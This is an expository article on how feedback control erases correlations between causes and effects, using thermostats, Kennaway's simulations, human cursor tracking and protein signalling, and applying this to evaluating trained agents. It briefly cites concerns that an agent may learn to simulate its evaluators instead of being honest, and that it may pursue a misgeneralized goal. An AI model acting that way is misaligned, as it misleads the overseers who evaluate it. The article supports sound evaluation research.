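# How to test what a trained agent tracks and controls when feedback hides the dependence

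## Background: feedback loops, causal graphs and the faithfulness assumption

A thermostat is a feedback control system, a device that acts on its surroundings to keep some quantity near a chosen value. Its heater works harder in colder weather, so over a winter the heater's output follows the weather closely while the room temperature barely changes. Yet the thermostat senses only the room temperature, and the weather affects it only by warming or cooling the room. An observer who took correlations for causes would wrongly infer a strong direct link from weather to heater, and would find little or no link between room temperature and heater, even though the thermostat directly connects them.

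Artificial agents that act repeatedly on their surroundings create the same problem. Training gives such an agent a policy, a rule for turning observations into actions. If the policy works well, the agent's actions cancel most of the disturbances that would have affected the result, which also removes much of the evidence of what the agent was responding to. The terms for describing this come partly from control engineering and partly from the statistics of causal inference.

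### The parts of a feedback loop

The notation here follows Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*. Arrows mean "directly influences":

```
R ──► E ──► O ──► P ◄── D
      ▲           │
      └───────────┘
```

| Symbol | Name | In a thermostat | In an agent trained to steer a simulated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | observed value | temperature at the sensor | position in the lane, as far as the camera input conveys it |
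| R | reference | setting of the dial | the position to which the agent keeps returning the car |
| E | error, R minus P | how much too cold the sensor is | distance from that position |
| O | output | heat from the heater | steering |
| D | disturbance | weather, open windows, visitors | crosswind, bends, a slippery road |

Gain, the remaining term, measures how strongly the output responds to a given error. A control system in this sense uses a source of energy to actively oppose change. Other things can keep a quantity constant without doing this, such as Kennaway's example of a nail that stops an object from moving.

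A little algebra shows what high gain does. Take a heater with continuously adjustable output and measure everything in degrees, so that D is the temperature the room would have without heating and O is the number of degrees the heater adds. Then P = O + D. The heater responds in proportion to the error, so O = k(R − P), where k is the gain. Both equations hold at once, and solving them together gives

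P = (kR + D) / (1 + k)  and  O = k(R − D) / (1 + k).

If the dial is set to 20 degrees, the gain is 100, and the unheated room would be at 5 degrees, the heater adds 14.85 degrees and the room sits at 19.85. A cold front then lowers the unheated temperature by 10 degrees. The heater's contribution rises by 9.9 degrees and the room cools by 0.1, which a thermometer that reads to the nearest half degree will usually miss. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* derives both results in more general form: the output mirrors the disturbance, and the observed value stays close to the reference. In this example, perfect instruments could still detect the heater and the room temperature moving together, but Kennaway's simulations show that a controller that accumulates error over time removes even that correlation.

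Marken draws the reference R inside the system and faults an older engineering tradition for drawing it in the environment, because that tradition confuses the task an experimenter sets with the state the organism is trying to reach. It is easy to make the same mistake with trained agents. Designers write the reward function, but the value to which an agent returns a variable depends on its policy, and training does not guarantee that this value matches the one the designers intended to reward. There may also be no single number inside the network that corresponds to R, and an evaluator usually has to infer R from where the variable settles.

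### Tracking, controlling and having a goal

It is easy to run together what an agent's actions depend on, what the agent holds steady, and what goal would explain both.

An agent tracks a variable when its actions depend causally on that variable. A street lamp with a light sensor tracks daylight, so covering the sensor turns the lamp on. The lamp cannot hold daylight steady, because it has no effect on daylight. Engineers call this an open loop. In a closed loop, the agent's actions change what it observes next.

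An agent controls a variable when its actions keep the variable near some value despite influences that would otherwise move it. For example, a car's cruise control keeps the car near a set speed on hills and in wind.

An agent's goals are harder to identify than what it tracks and controls. Two identical thermostats set to 20 degrees, one in a nursery and one in a room full of violins, track and control the same thing for different ends. Marken would resist separating goals from control, at least for organisms, because on the theory Marken defends, an organism's purpose is simply to keep a perception at its reference. But an agent can also hold something steady as a means to something else. A delivery robot might keep its battery charged for the sake of the battery reading or for the sake of the deliveries, and an observer could tell which only in an unusual situation, such as when a last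 delivery would drain the battery.

Kennaway's candle example shows that what a device tracks, what it controls and what it is for can differ even in a thermostat. If a lit candle is placed next to the thermostat, the sensor warms a little, the heater cuts back, and the sensor settles again near the dial setting while the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat has no candle detector, though an observer who noticed that candles go with reduced heating might look for one. It responds the same way to a candle, a crowd of people or a warm spell. It does track the candle in the loose sense, since lighting one changes the heater's output, but this dependence runs entirely through the sensor. If the sensor were kept at a fixed temperature by other means, the candle would make no difference. The example also shows that the controlled variable is the temperature at the sensor, which nobody had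 reason to distinguish from the room's temperature because the two ordinarily move together. With the candle lit, the thermostat controls the sensor's temperature but doesn't provide the comfortable room it was bought for.

### Causal graphs and two assumptions about them

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly influences the second. Standard causal graphs contain no cycles, so they can't represent a feedback loop directly. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, shows how to remove the cycle by giving each variable a separate node at each time. For example, temperature now affects the heater a moment later, which affects temperature after that, so the arrows never lead back to an earlier node.

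Two assumptions connect such a graph to data. The first is the Markov condition, which holds that once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, nothing else in the graph gives further information about that variable, except its own direct and indirect effects. Kennaway's slogan for it is "no correlation without causation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes suffers from potassium deficiency, which makes her likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65 percent on days when she eats a banana and about 12 percent on other days, though the bananas do not cause the migraines. Once Cheryl knows whether she has the deficiency, knowing whether she ate a banana does not help her predict a migraine, as the graph implies.

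Faithfulness is the converse, "no causation without correlation". More exactly, it requires every statistical independence among the variables, including independence given the values of other variables, to follow from the graph and the Markov condition. If the graph is a single arrow from x to y, faithfulness rules out x and y being independent, which the Markov condition alone would allow.

Researchers assume faithfulness because the Markov condition alone does not justify leaving an arrow out of a causal graph. Weinberger explains that a graph with arrows between every pair of variables satisfies the condition whatever the data look like. Faithfulness justifies leaving an arrow out by treating a missing correlation as evidence that one variable does not cause the other. That inference fails in the thermostat's log.

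### Watching, setting and nudging

Everything so far concerns observational data, which come from a system running as it normally does. An intervention changes part of the system from outside. If a coin toss decided whether Cheryl ate a banana, her chance of a migraine would be 26 percent either way, so bananas would no longer appear dangerous.

The coin toss is a hard intervention, which means it sets a variable so that the usual causes no longer affect it. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines) gives the drug trial as the typical case. Random assignment decides who gets the drug, so a patient's age can no longer influence treatment, and any remaining association between treatment and recovery cannot come from age. In the graph, a hard intervention deletes every arrow into the variable it sets. A soft intervention leaves those arrows in place and changes how the variable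 behaves. The paper's example is giving people an extra $10,000 a year, which leaves their incomes still dependent on education and family background. Because a hard intervention cuts off the variable's normal causes, the resulting data can't show what they are. A soft intervention avoids this problem, but hidden common causes can still produce misleading associations.

A controlled variable is difficult to set from outside because the controller resists the change. If someone brings a portable heater into a room to raise its temperature, the thermostat turns the main heater down, so the portable heater is only one more disturbance. To set the temperature, they must overpower the main heater, and then, as Kennaway points out, the system is in a state that may reveal little about how it normally works. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, makes a related point about the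 Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed by adjusting its steam supply. Fixing the speed from outside would destroy the governor's function. Evaluators of simulated agents can overwrite a variable in the program at every step, which makes hard interventions simple to perform but still cuts the feedback loop. The test for the controlled variable uses disturbances instead.

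### Why exact cancellation was supposed to be rare

Defenders of faithfulness have long known that it can fail. Exercise burns calories, but it also makes people hungry, and the extra food could in principle exactly replace the calories burned. If α is the direct effect of exercise on a person's calorie balance, β is its effect on eating and γ is the effect of eating on the balance, then the total effect is α + βγ, which is zero only if α = −βγ.

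Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed much of this approach to causal discovery, proved that such combinations have measure zero in linear models. The possible values of α, β and γ fill a three-dimensional space, and those that cancel exactly form a surface within it. A surface has no volume, so three values drawn at random from any smooth distribution have zero probability of cancelling exactly.

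The proof is sound, but its relevance depends on how the parameter values arise. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares the case to rational numbers, which also have measure zero among the real numbers but come up constantly because people do not pick numbers at random from the number line. Organisms do not get their parameters at random either. Andersen describes sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells work together to keep the internal salt balance constant across a wide range of outside conditions. Ancestors with poorly matched mechanisms would have died, so the surviving slugs are the ones in which internal and external salinity look unrelated. Training selects in a similar way. An algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping a car in its lane adjusts the policy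 toward settings under which the wind does not affect the car's position.

Feedback weakens the defense further, because it can hide a dependence without finely matched parameters. Weinberger (2023) argues that the measure-zero argument does not apply to thermostats and governors, whose failures of faithfulness do not come from two paths that happen to cancel. The thermostat above does not need an exact gain to suppress the effect of the weather. About 2 percent of a change in the weather reaches the room at a gain of 50, and about half a percent at a gain of 200.

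*The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) compares US inflation after the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room that has acquired a reasonably good thermostat. The Federal Reserve held growth in the money supply to 3.2 percent a year between 1988 and 1997, while money was changing hands faster and faster, and raised it to 7.5 percent when that trend reversed. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that money is unrelated to prices, the opposite of what Friedman believed.

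One serious reply in defense of faithfulness is that real controllers are imperfect. The Watt governor lets engine speed vary slightly with the workload, as Weinberger (2025) stresses, so a dependence remains and enough data would reveal it. But an observer needs roughly 80,000 independent samples for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01. *When Dependence Disappears*, a paper on nonlinear systems, argues on these grounds that near-independence misleads causal discovery in practice just as exact independence does.

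Weinberger (2023) offers the other reply and thinks these failures do not harm causal inference. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat has no long-run effect on the room's temperature, so a long-run graph without an arrow from the oven to the temperature is correct. This seems right for predicting the room's temperature, but the graph is little help in finding out what the thermostat responds to, because that dependence appears in brief departures from the set temperature, which the long-run graph leaves out.

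### Why an evaluator cares

A second heating system has no thermometer in the room. It measures the outdoor temperature and looks up how much heat the house needs. Through an ordinary winter, both systems keep the room at 20 degrees, vary their heat with the outdoor temperature, and get the same score on any measure of comfort. If somebody leaves a window open, the thermostat makes up for the lost heat, but the second system lets the room go cold because it responds only to disturbances it measures.

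Even when an agent performs its task perfectly, its internal model can remain ambiguous. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and perfectly predicts the effects of both for its current patients. Blood pressure also influences the outcome. The AI might have either of two internal models, both of which match everything observable in those patients, where the first treatment succeeds 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. The models disagree about what happens if a further drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under one, the second treatment is better, succeeding 80 percent of the time against 20 percent for the first. Under the other, the first is better, at 80 percent against 40 percent. An observer who has only the AI's record with its current patients cannot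 determine which model it has, and so cannot predict which treatment it will prescribe once blood pressure is fixed.

Training can likewise fail to distinguish between goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained in mazes to pursue objects with a particular color and shape. If the color and shape always occur together, an agent that follows only the color gets as much reward as one that follows only the shape. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a similar concern about honesty, that an agent may learn to simulate its evaluators' judgments instead of learning to be honest, even if those judgments were always correct during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides its test levels into those that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute and those that do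 not. A higher score or a longer run on the second kind of level does not help distinguish the two goals.

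## How successful control erases the correlations between causes and effects

The thermostat in the earlier example let about one percent of a change in the weather reach the room. Real instruments have errors, and once those errors are larger than the change that reaches the room, the correlation between the weather and the room temperature nearly disappears.

### A proportional controller and a noisy thermometer

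With the reference R set to zero, so that every quantity measures a departure from the desired value, the earlier solutions for the room temperature and the heater's output become

P = D / (1 + k)  and  O = −kD / (1 + k).

With a gain of 99, P is one hundredth of D. Suppose that D has a standard deviation of 1 degree and that a tester reads P from a thermometer whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. Suppose also that the controller has its own sensor, which has no error. With the controller off, the reading is D plus the error, and its correlation with D is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995. With the controller on, the part of the reading that comes from D has a standard deviation of only 0.01, a tenth of the error's, and the correlation falls to 0.01/√(0.01² + 0.1²), or about 0.10. The reading's correlation with O is also weak, about −0.10, even though P is the only thing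 O responds to. O is still an exact multiple of D, so the correlation between O and D is −1.

The table repeats the calculation for other gains. Its last column gives the number of independent readings the tester would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation.

| Gain | Share of D that reaches P | Correlation of measured P with D | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | all | 0.995 | about 4 |
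| 9 | 1/10 | 0.71 | about 13 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0.10 | about 790 |
| 999 | 1/1,000 | 0.01 | about 78,500 |

Once the thermometer's error dominates, the tester needs a hundred times as much data for each tenfold increase in gain. A better thermometer would solve the problem for this controller, but even a perfect one would not show O and P moving together for the next controller.

### A controller that accumulates error

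A proportional heater gives out heat only while the room is too cold, so it always leaves the room slightly too cold. Engineers often avoid this by making the controller accumulate error. The output keeps rising for as long as the room is too cold and stops rising only when the error reaches zero. Kennaway's first example is a controller of this kind:

rate of change of O = k(R − P)  and  P = O + D.

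The gain k is 100 per second. If D jumps to a new value and stays there, P jumps with it and returns to R within a few hundredths of a second, while O settles at R − D. Biologists call such a return to R perfect adaptation.

Kennaway simulated this system for 1,000 seconds in steps of a thousandth of a second, with R fixed at zero. D varied smoothly and at random with a standard deviation of 1, and its value at one moment was unrelated to its value a second or more later. The controller therefore had plenty of time to respond, and it held the spread of P to 1/23.2 of the spread of D. These were the correlations:

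| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | no, only by way of P | −0.999 |

(One sentence in the paper lists the correlation between O and D among those indistinguishable from zero. That is a slip, since the paper's own table and the rest of its argument have −0.999.)

Neighboring time steps are nearly identical, so a million of them hold much less information than a million independent samples would. To find out how large a correlation could arise by chance, Kennaway generated pairs of unrelated series with the same smoothness as D. Over 1,000 runs, their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.023, the same as for about 1,900 independent samples. Kennaway therefore treats correlations below about 0.05 in magnitude as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, only the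 pair with no direct causal link has a detectable correlation.

Passive systems that settle into equilibrium don't behave like this. If someone slowly pushes a ball resting in a bowl, the ball moves up the side until gravity balances the push. The ball's position and the restoring force are both proportional to the push, so all three correlate strongly.

### Why a variable does not correlate with its own rate of change

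The near-zero correlation between O and P follows from the theorem that, in the long run, a bounded quantity that keeps varying has no correlation with its own rate of change. For example, a lift in a tall building passes the third floor on the way up about as often as on the way down, so knowing that it is at the third floor doesn't help you guess whether it is rising or falling.

For the proof, let x be the quantity, ẋ its rate of change, and m its average over a record that starts at time a, ends at time b and lasts T. The covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, is the average of (x − m)ẋ over the record. But (x − m)ẋ is the rate of change of ½(x − m)², so adding it up over the whole record leaves only the values at the two ends:

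covariance = [(x(b) − m)² − (x(a) − m)²] / 2T.

If x ends where it began, this expression is exactly zero. Otherwise, the bracket can't exceed a fixed size, because x is bounded, while T grows with the length of the record, so the covariance shrinks toward zero. The correlation shrinks too, provided that x and ẋ keep varying enough that the standard deviations in the denominator don't also shrink. This result depends on x being bounded. The exponential function eᵗ, which grows without limit, equals its own rate of change and so correlates with it perfectly.

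With R at zero, O in Kennaway's controller changes at the rate −kP. If O stays bounded, as it does when a stable controller faces a bounded disturbance, the long-run correlation between O and P is zero at any gain.

The other two correlations in the table follow from this one. Since P = O + D, and O has no covariance with P, the covariance of P with D must equal the variance of P. The correlation between P and D is then the standard deviation of P divided by that of D, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The same reasoning gives −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999, for O and D. The 0.043 therefore reflects D's influence on P rather than chance, even though it falls below the 0.05 threshold that Kennaway derived from unrelated series. It equals the fraction of the disturbance that the controller fails to remove. For a disturbance this slow, a tenfold increase in gain would make the correlation about ten times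 smaller.

A cause and its effect can appear unrelated even under measures more general than the correlation coefficient, which picks up only straight-line relationships. Kennaway shows this with a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. Someone turning the dial on a power supply can produce any smooth pattern of current, within the limits of the equipment, yet current and voltage have zero correlation. If the voltage follows a sine wave, a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, and a more general measure of dependence, such as mutual information, would detect the relationship. But if the voltage varies at random, and the observer samples it at intervals longer than the time over which it stays related to its own past, the plot becomes a shapeless cloud and the mutual information vanishes too.

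A reader of Kennaway's 2009 blog post *causality does not imply correlation* objected that a rate of change depends on earlier values as well as the present one, and that a suitable transformation of the data would restore the correlation. This is correct, since P correlates perfectly with the rate of change of O in exact data from the simulation. But an observer would have no reason to compute that rate without first suspecting that the controller accumulates error. The observer also needs frequent and accurate records, because taking differences between successive readings magnifies their errors.

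### A moving reference and a partly measured disturbance

The reference can also move, as when a driver slows down for a village. In Kennaway's second example, R varies in the same way as D but independently of it. O now has to both follow R and cancel D, and it correlates with R at 0.717 and with D at −0.718. P follows R almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998. The error E, which is the only variable O directly responds to, correlates with O at −0.002 and with every other variable at less than 0.04 in absolute value. Four pairs of variables are strongly correlated, but only one of those pairs, O and P, has a direct causal link.

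Control still erases correlations when the accumulation happens in the environment instead of the controller. This arrangement is closer to steering, where holding the wheel to one side carries the car steadily across the lane. The controller here is proportional, so O is an exact multiple of E and the two correlate perfectly. Yet O correlates at only −0.041 with P and 0.034 with R, even though E is the difference between them. A disturbance that adds to the output, like a steady sideways push, correlates with O at −0.527, while a disturbance that shifts P directly doesn't correlate with any of the other variables.

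An observer who can measure D can still find some dependence. In the first example, P = O + D, so among moments when D has the same value, a higher O always goes with a higher P, and the correlation between O and P conditional on D is 1. But D stands for every influence on P apart from the controller's own output, and nobody measures all of those.

Kennaway's third example shows that leaving even a small part of D unmeasured can hide the relationship between O and P. It splits D into a measured part, with nine tenths of the variance, and an unmeasured part with the remaining tenth. With all of D measured, O + D would equal P and correlate with it perfectly. The sum of O and the measured part alone has a correlation with P of only 0.132. Adjusting O and P statistically for the measured part does not help, as Kennaway's figures imply a correlation of about 0.13 after the adjustment. The unmeasured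 part has a standard deviation of 0.318, while P's is only 0.046, so the variation the observer misses is much larger than the variation in P. Better control makes the problem worse because it reduces P's variation further.

Even a complete record of D would reveal only the environment's half of the loop. The conditional correlation is 1 because more heat makes a warmer room. An evaluator who wants to know the agent's policy needs the controller's rule, which has the opposite sign because a warmer room leads to less heat. Conditioning on D does not reveal that rule.

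### Slow and fast disturbances

A controller can cancel only what it has time to respond to, so the correlations depend on how quickly the disturbance changes. The simplest case is a disturbance that rises and falls as a sine wave. If it does so at ω radians per second, the equations of the accumulating controller give a correlation of ω/√(ω² + k²) between P and D, and −k/√(ω² + k²) between O and D. With the gain at 100 per second:

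| Time for one full cycle of D | P with D | O with D | O with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 seconds | 0.01 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.63 seconds | 0.10 | −0.995 | 0 |
| 0.063 seconds | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 0.0063 seconds | 0.995 | −0.10 | 0 |

In the top row, control is nearly perfect and the output O mirrors the disturbance D. In the bottom row, P follows D almost as if there were no controller, and O has little relation to either. The controller is the same in both rows. Similarly, an agent with a fixed policy could produce opposite patterns of correlation in two environments that differ only in how fast the disturbances change. The correlation between O and P is zero in every row because the theorem holds however fast the disturbance changes.

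Kennaway simulated the fast case with random disturbances, lowering the gain to 1 per second and making D unrelated to its own values more than a tenth of a second earlier. The correlations were completely different from those in the slow case, but they still violated faithfulness. O and P remained uncorrelated. In the versions with a moving reference or a partly measured disturbance, Kennaway found no correlation between O and any other variable, so a method that works from correlations cannot connect O to anything. At intermediate speeds the two patterns mix. Kennaway expects the result to be "merely confusing" when a system contains several controllers that work at different speeds and one sets the reference for another.

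Delays also limit what a controller can cancel. If the output takes a time λ to reach P, as when hot water travels along a pipe, Kennaway's first controller is stable only with a gain below about 1/λ. Within that limit, the correlations hardly change. Shifting one series in time to allow for the delay doesn't restore the missing correlations.

### Why a longer record does not help

The controller's correlations barely change when its settings do, unlike the exact cancellation in the earlier exercise example. Reducing the gain from 100 to 90 leaves the correlation between O and P at zero and raises the correlation between P and D from 0.043 to roughly 0.048. This is why Kennaway calls these violations of faithfulness robust.

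A longer record only brings the measured correlation between O and P closer to zero, because the values at the two ends of the record matter less. Sampling more often does not help either. The correlation between P and D is small but not zero, so an analyst with enough data and accurate enough instruments would eventually establish that it is real. But it would still be only 0.043, compared with −0.999 between two variables with no direct link.

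### Friedman's thermostat

Economists know this problem from monetary policy. Friedman's comparison of the Federal Reserve to a thermostat rests on the equation MV = Py, where M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how often a dollar changes hands in a year), P is the price level and y is production. Inflation is therefore roughly money growth plus velocity growth minus production growth. To keep inflation steady, the Fed has to adjust money growth to offset changes in the other two. Friedman credits it with doing so during an unusual swing in velocity, which peaked in 1997 at nearly 20 percent above trend and was back on trend by the second quarter of 2003. In the notation used here, inflation is the observed value, money growth is the Fed's output, and velocity and production are the disturbance.

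Friedman's article was about the Fed's improved performance and drew no lesson for statisticians. The economist Nick Rowe drew one in his version, which *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes. Two econometricians study the records of a house with a good thermostat and an oil furnace. One concludes that burning oil makes it colder outside. The other concludes that warm weather reduces the burning of oil. They agree that neither oil nor weather affects the temperature indoors, so they switch off the furnace to save money. The house goes cold, even though the second econometrician was right about how weather affects oil use.

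Rowe also told a version of the story about a car, which The American Prospect passed on to political scientists. A passenger who knows nothing about driving watches someone hold a steady speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down while the speed stays the same, so the passenger could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect speed.

The Fed's actions take much longer to work than a room thermostat's. Friedman puts the delay between a change in money growth and a significant effect on prices at about two years. By the rule of thumb for delays above, a controller that reacted only to observed inflation would need such a low gain that it would cope badly with a swing in velocity lasting about thirteen years, so the Fed probably relied on forecasts as well. Successful control removes the correlation between money growth and inflation with or without forecasts,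 so we can't tell from the missing correlation which method the Fed used.

### People tracking a cursor

The same pattern appears in people. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes experiments in which a practiced subject used a control stick to keep a cursor, a short bar of light that moved up and down a screen, level with a row of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position to the sum of the stick's position and a smoothly varying random number. The subject could learn about the random number only from the cursor.

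Over a typical one-minute run, the cursor strayed from its place by about 2 percent of full scale. The correlation between the disturbance and the stick was normally above .99 in absolute value, and Powers could often reach .998 in the simpler tasks. The cursor's correlation with either the stick or the disturbance was normally below .1, and well-practiced subjects often produced a correlation that was zero to two significant figures. So the stick's movements correlated almost perfectly with a disturbance the subject could not see, and hardly at all with the cursor, even though the disturbance could only reach the subject through the cursor.

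Powers first used regular sine waves as disturbances. After a critic suggested that subjects were memorizing them, Powers switched to a random sequence that would repeat only after 37,000 hours. Powers gives typical figures and doesn't say how many people took part. That would be a serious weakness if the claim were about how people differ, but the results here mainly confirm what the algebra predicts for any good controller. Powers estimated the subjects' gain at 30 or more and thought the data suggested that they accumulated error. If they did, the theorem about rates of change would explain the near-zero correlation between cursor and stick.

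Mansell and Carey's *A perceptual control revolution?* (2015) reports that the psychologist Richard Marken replicated these findings with other quantities, such as a position in two dimensions and the relative distance between objects. Kennaway also cites a 2011 experiment by Marken and Horth, in which people moved a mouse to keep a cursor on a target despite disturbances of varying difficulty. If the cursor's movements simply caused the hand's movements, the correlation between them should rise as people track better. Marken and Horth found that the correlation was very low however well people tracked.

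MindReadings' *Nature of Control* offers a similar task online. The correlation between cursor and mouse usually falls between −.2 and .2, while the correlation between the mouse and the invisible disturbance is usually stronger than −.99. A companion demonstration by Marken, *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, compares the cursor's movements in two periods of tracking. The better a person controls the cursor, the less its movements in one period resemble those in the other. This is hard to explain if the cursor's movements are a stimulus that triggers the hand's response, but it makes sense if good control removes most of the disturbance's effect and leaves mainly the person's own small errors, which do not repeat.

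Powers also tried a display with four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other, and the subject picked one to hold still. The correlations between the stick and the ignored cursors ranged from 0 to .8, because the stick was moving them. The correlation with the chosen cursor was normally below .1. An observer who ranked the cursors by the strength of their correlation with the subject's actions would often rank the controlled cursor last.

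## What causal discovery can still recover from a regulated system

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a causal graph from data. One large family, called constraint-based, does this by testing for independence. Its standard example, the PC algorithm, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It tests each pair for independence, first over all the data, then among cases that agree on one other variable, then on two, and so on. It deletes the link as soon as a test finds independence. It then works out the directions of as many of the remaining links as it can. Deleting a link this way is valid only if faithfulness holds, and a regulated system violates faithfulness, so the algorithm deletes real links.

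In Kennaway's first controller, the observed value P had a correlation of 0.002 with the output O and 0.043 with the disturbance D. If the PC algorithm treats both correlations as zero, it deletes the O-P and D-P links, which are the only real ones, and keeps a link between O and D, which do not affect each other directly. O and P correlate perfectly across moments with the same D, but the algorithm never tests this because it has already deleted the link between them.

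More data does not help, because once the sample is large enough to distinguish 0.043 from zero, the algorithm keeps the link between P and D. O and P are then unrelated overall but related given D, which is the usual sign of two separate causes with a common effect. The algorithm therefore returns the graph O → D ← P, in which the heater and the room temperature both cause the weather.

### Perfect adaptation in a bathtub

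Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, explain what such a graph does represent. Their simplest example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone widens the drain, water leaves faster, so the level and the pressure at the drain fall until the outflow matches the inflow again. The level and pressure stay lower, but the outflow returns to its original rate, so it has perfectly adapted to the size of the drain.

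Kennaway does not count the bathtub as a control system, since nothing in it actively opposes change. But the algebra is similar, because the water level accumulates the difference between inflow and outflow as Kennaway's controller accumulates error.

To find out what affects what at equilibrium, Blom and Mooij use causal ordering, a method from the economist Herbert Simon. It finds the order in which one can solve a set of equations. The algorithm pairs each equation with a variable that the equation can determine, and it groups together any variables that can only be solved for jointly. It then draws arrows from each variable to the other equations that contain it. In the bathtub, most of the equations end up paired with a different variable from the one whose movement they describe:

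| Equation | What it describes while the water is changing | What it determines at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow | the tap supplies water at a fixed rate | inflow |
| Level | the level rises in proportion to inflow minus outflow | outflow, which must equal inflow |
| Outflow | the outflow moves toward a value proportional to drain size times pressure | pressure |
| Pressure | the pressure moves toward a value proportional to the level | level |

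We therefore solve for the inflow first, then the outflow, the pressure, and the level. The drain's size appears only in the outflow equation, which determines the pressure, so a lasting change to the drain changes the pressure and the level but not the outflow.

Blom and Mooij draw two graphs from this. The causal ordering graph includes the equations, so it shows what happens if someone alters a particular mechanism. The Markov ordering graph leaves the equations out and shows which variables are independent at equilibrium. For the bathtub it is

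```
inflow ──► outflow ──► pressure ──► level
                          ▲
                     drain size
```

This graph gets the independences right. For example, once we know the pressure, knowing the inflow does not help us predict the level. Denver Dash had earlier simulated the bathtub until it reached equilibrium, run the PC algorithm on the results and got the same graph. But its arrows do not describe how the bathtub works, because it has an arrow from outflow to pressure when it is pressure that pushes water out of the drain. Someone who read the arrows as mechanisms would expect any change to the outflow's mechanism, such as widening the drain, to affect the pressure by changing the outflow. In the long run, widening the drain changes the pressure but not the outflow.

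Causal ordering gives a similar result for Kennaway's controller. O changes at the rate k(R − P), so at equilibrium P must equal R. That determines P, and P = O + D then determines O. The graph of independences is R → P → O ← D, which fits the correlations that Kennaway found when both R and D varied slowly. It correctly predicts that a lasting change in the weather will change the heater's output but not the room temperature. But an evaluator who read the graph as a description of the policy would wrongly conclude that the controller senses the weather, when it responds only to R and P.

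### Testing for perfect adaptation

The most direct test is to change an input, keep recording, and see whether the variables that change return to their earlier values. Blom and Mooij also give a test for when an experimenter can measure the system only at equilibrium. The experimenter makes a soft intervention on the equation for one variable's rate of change and waits for the system to settle. The system is capable of perfect adaptation if that variable's equilibrium value has not changed, or if the intervention has changed the equilibrium value of some variable that is not downstream of it in the graph of independences.

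Widening the bathtub's drain meets the first condition, because it alters the outflow's mechanism but not the eventual outflow. A model of viral infection meets the second. Its immune response grows in proportion to the number of infected cells and fades at a fixed rate, so at equilibrium those two rates alone determine how many cells are infected. If the body starts producing more of the cells that the virus attacks, the number of infected cells rises for a while and then returns to its old level. Altering the immune response's own equation does change the number of infected cells, even though that number is upstream of the immune response in the equilibrium graph.

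To use the test, the experimenter must know which mechanism the intervention alters and assume that the intervention changes everything downstream in the causal ordering graph. Learning the graph of independences from data also requires faithfulness, but only to the equilibrium graph. A system that fails the test may still adapt perfectly, because the test's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Blom and Mooij's example of a basic enzyme reaction, the graphs show the adaptation only after the equations are rewritten.

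### Protein signals in single cells

Blom and Mooij then turn to a set of single-cell protein measurements often used as a benchmark for causal discovery. Sachs and colleagues, who published the data, used it to recover the chain RAF → MEK → ERK, in which each protein activates the next. Blom and Mooij's alternative model adds a fourth protein, RAS, at the start of the chain, and ERK suppresses RAS. When the last step of the chain is saturated, RAS, RAF and MEK adapt perfectly to changes in the input, and only ERK shows a lasting effect.

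The two models predict different effects when a drug stops MEK from activating ERK. If the chain is correct, only ERK should change. In Blom and Mooij's simulation, weaker suppression by ERK lets RAS, RAF and MEK all rise. In the real cells, the drug raised active RAF and MEK and reduced active ERK.

| Observation in the cells | Does the chain predict it? | Does the adaptive model predict it? |
|---|---|---|
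| RAF and MEK vary together | yes | yes |
| MEK and ERK show no dependence | no | no |
| The drug changes RAF | no | yes |
| The drug changes MEK | no | yes |
| The drug changes ERK | yes | yes |

The adaptive model's better score is only limited evidence in its favor. Blom and Mooij point out that a model with so many parameters can fit many things, and they do not claim that theirs is realistic. Neither model explains why MEK and ERK look independent (p = 0.35) when MEK is supposed to activate ERK directly. Blom and Mooij suggest that the measurements may have come too late to detect ERK's response, since other experiments have found strong correlations between the two. Another chemical in the dataset, which should stimulate the whole pathway, had effects that are hard to explain with either model.

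The simulated version is more informative about causal discovery because its true mechanism is known. Blom and Mooij applied a simple algorithm that returns X as a cause of Y when an experimenter's choice affects X, X and Y are dependent, and the choice gives no further information about Y once X is known. With the MEK drug as the experimenter's choice, the algorithm returned MEK as a cause of RAF but not RAF as a cause of MEK. MEK does influence RAF in this model, through ERK and RAS, but the algorithm missed that RAF directly activates MEK. Other researchers have reported similar reversals in real protein data, and perfect adaptation is one possible explanation. In the data from Sachs and colleagues, however, the algorithm found no variables that met its three conditions at the 1 percent significance level.

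### Whether the right time scale solves the problem

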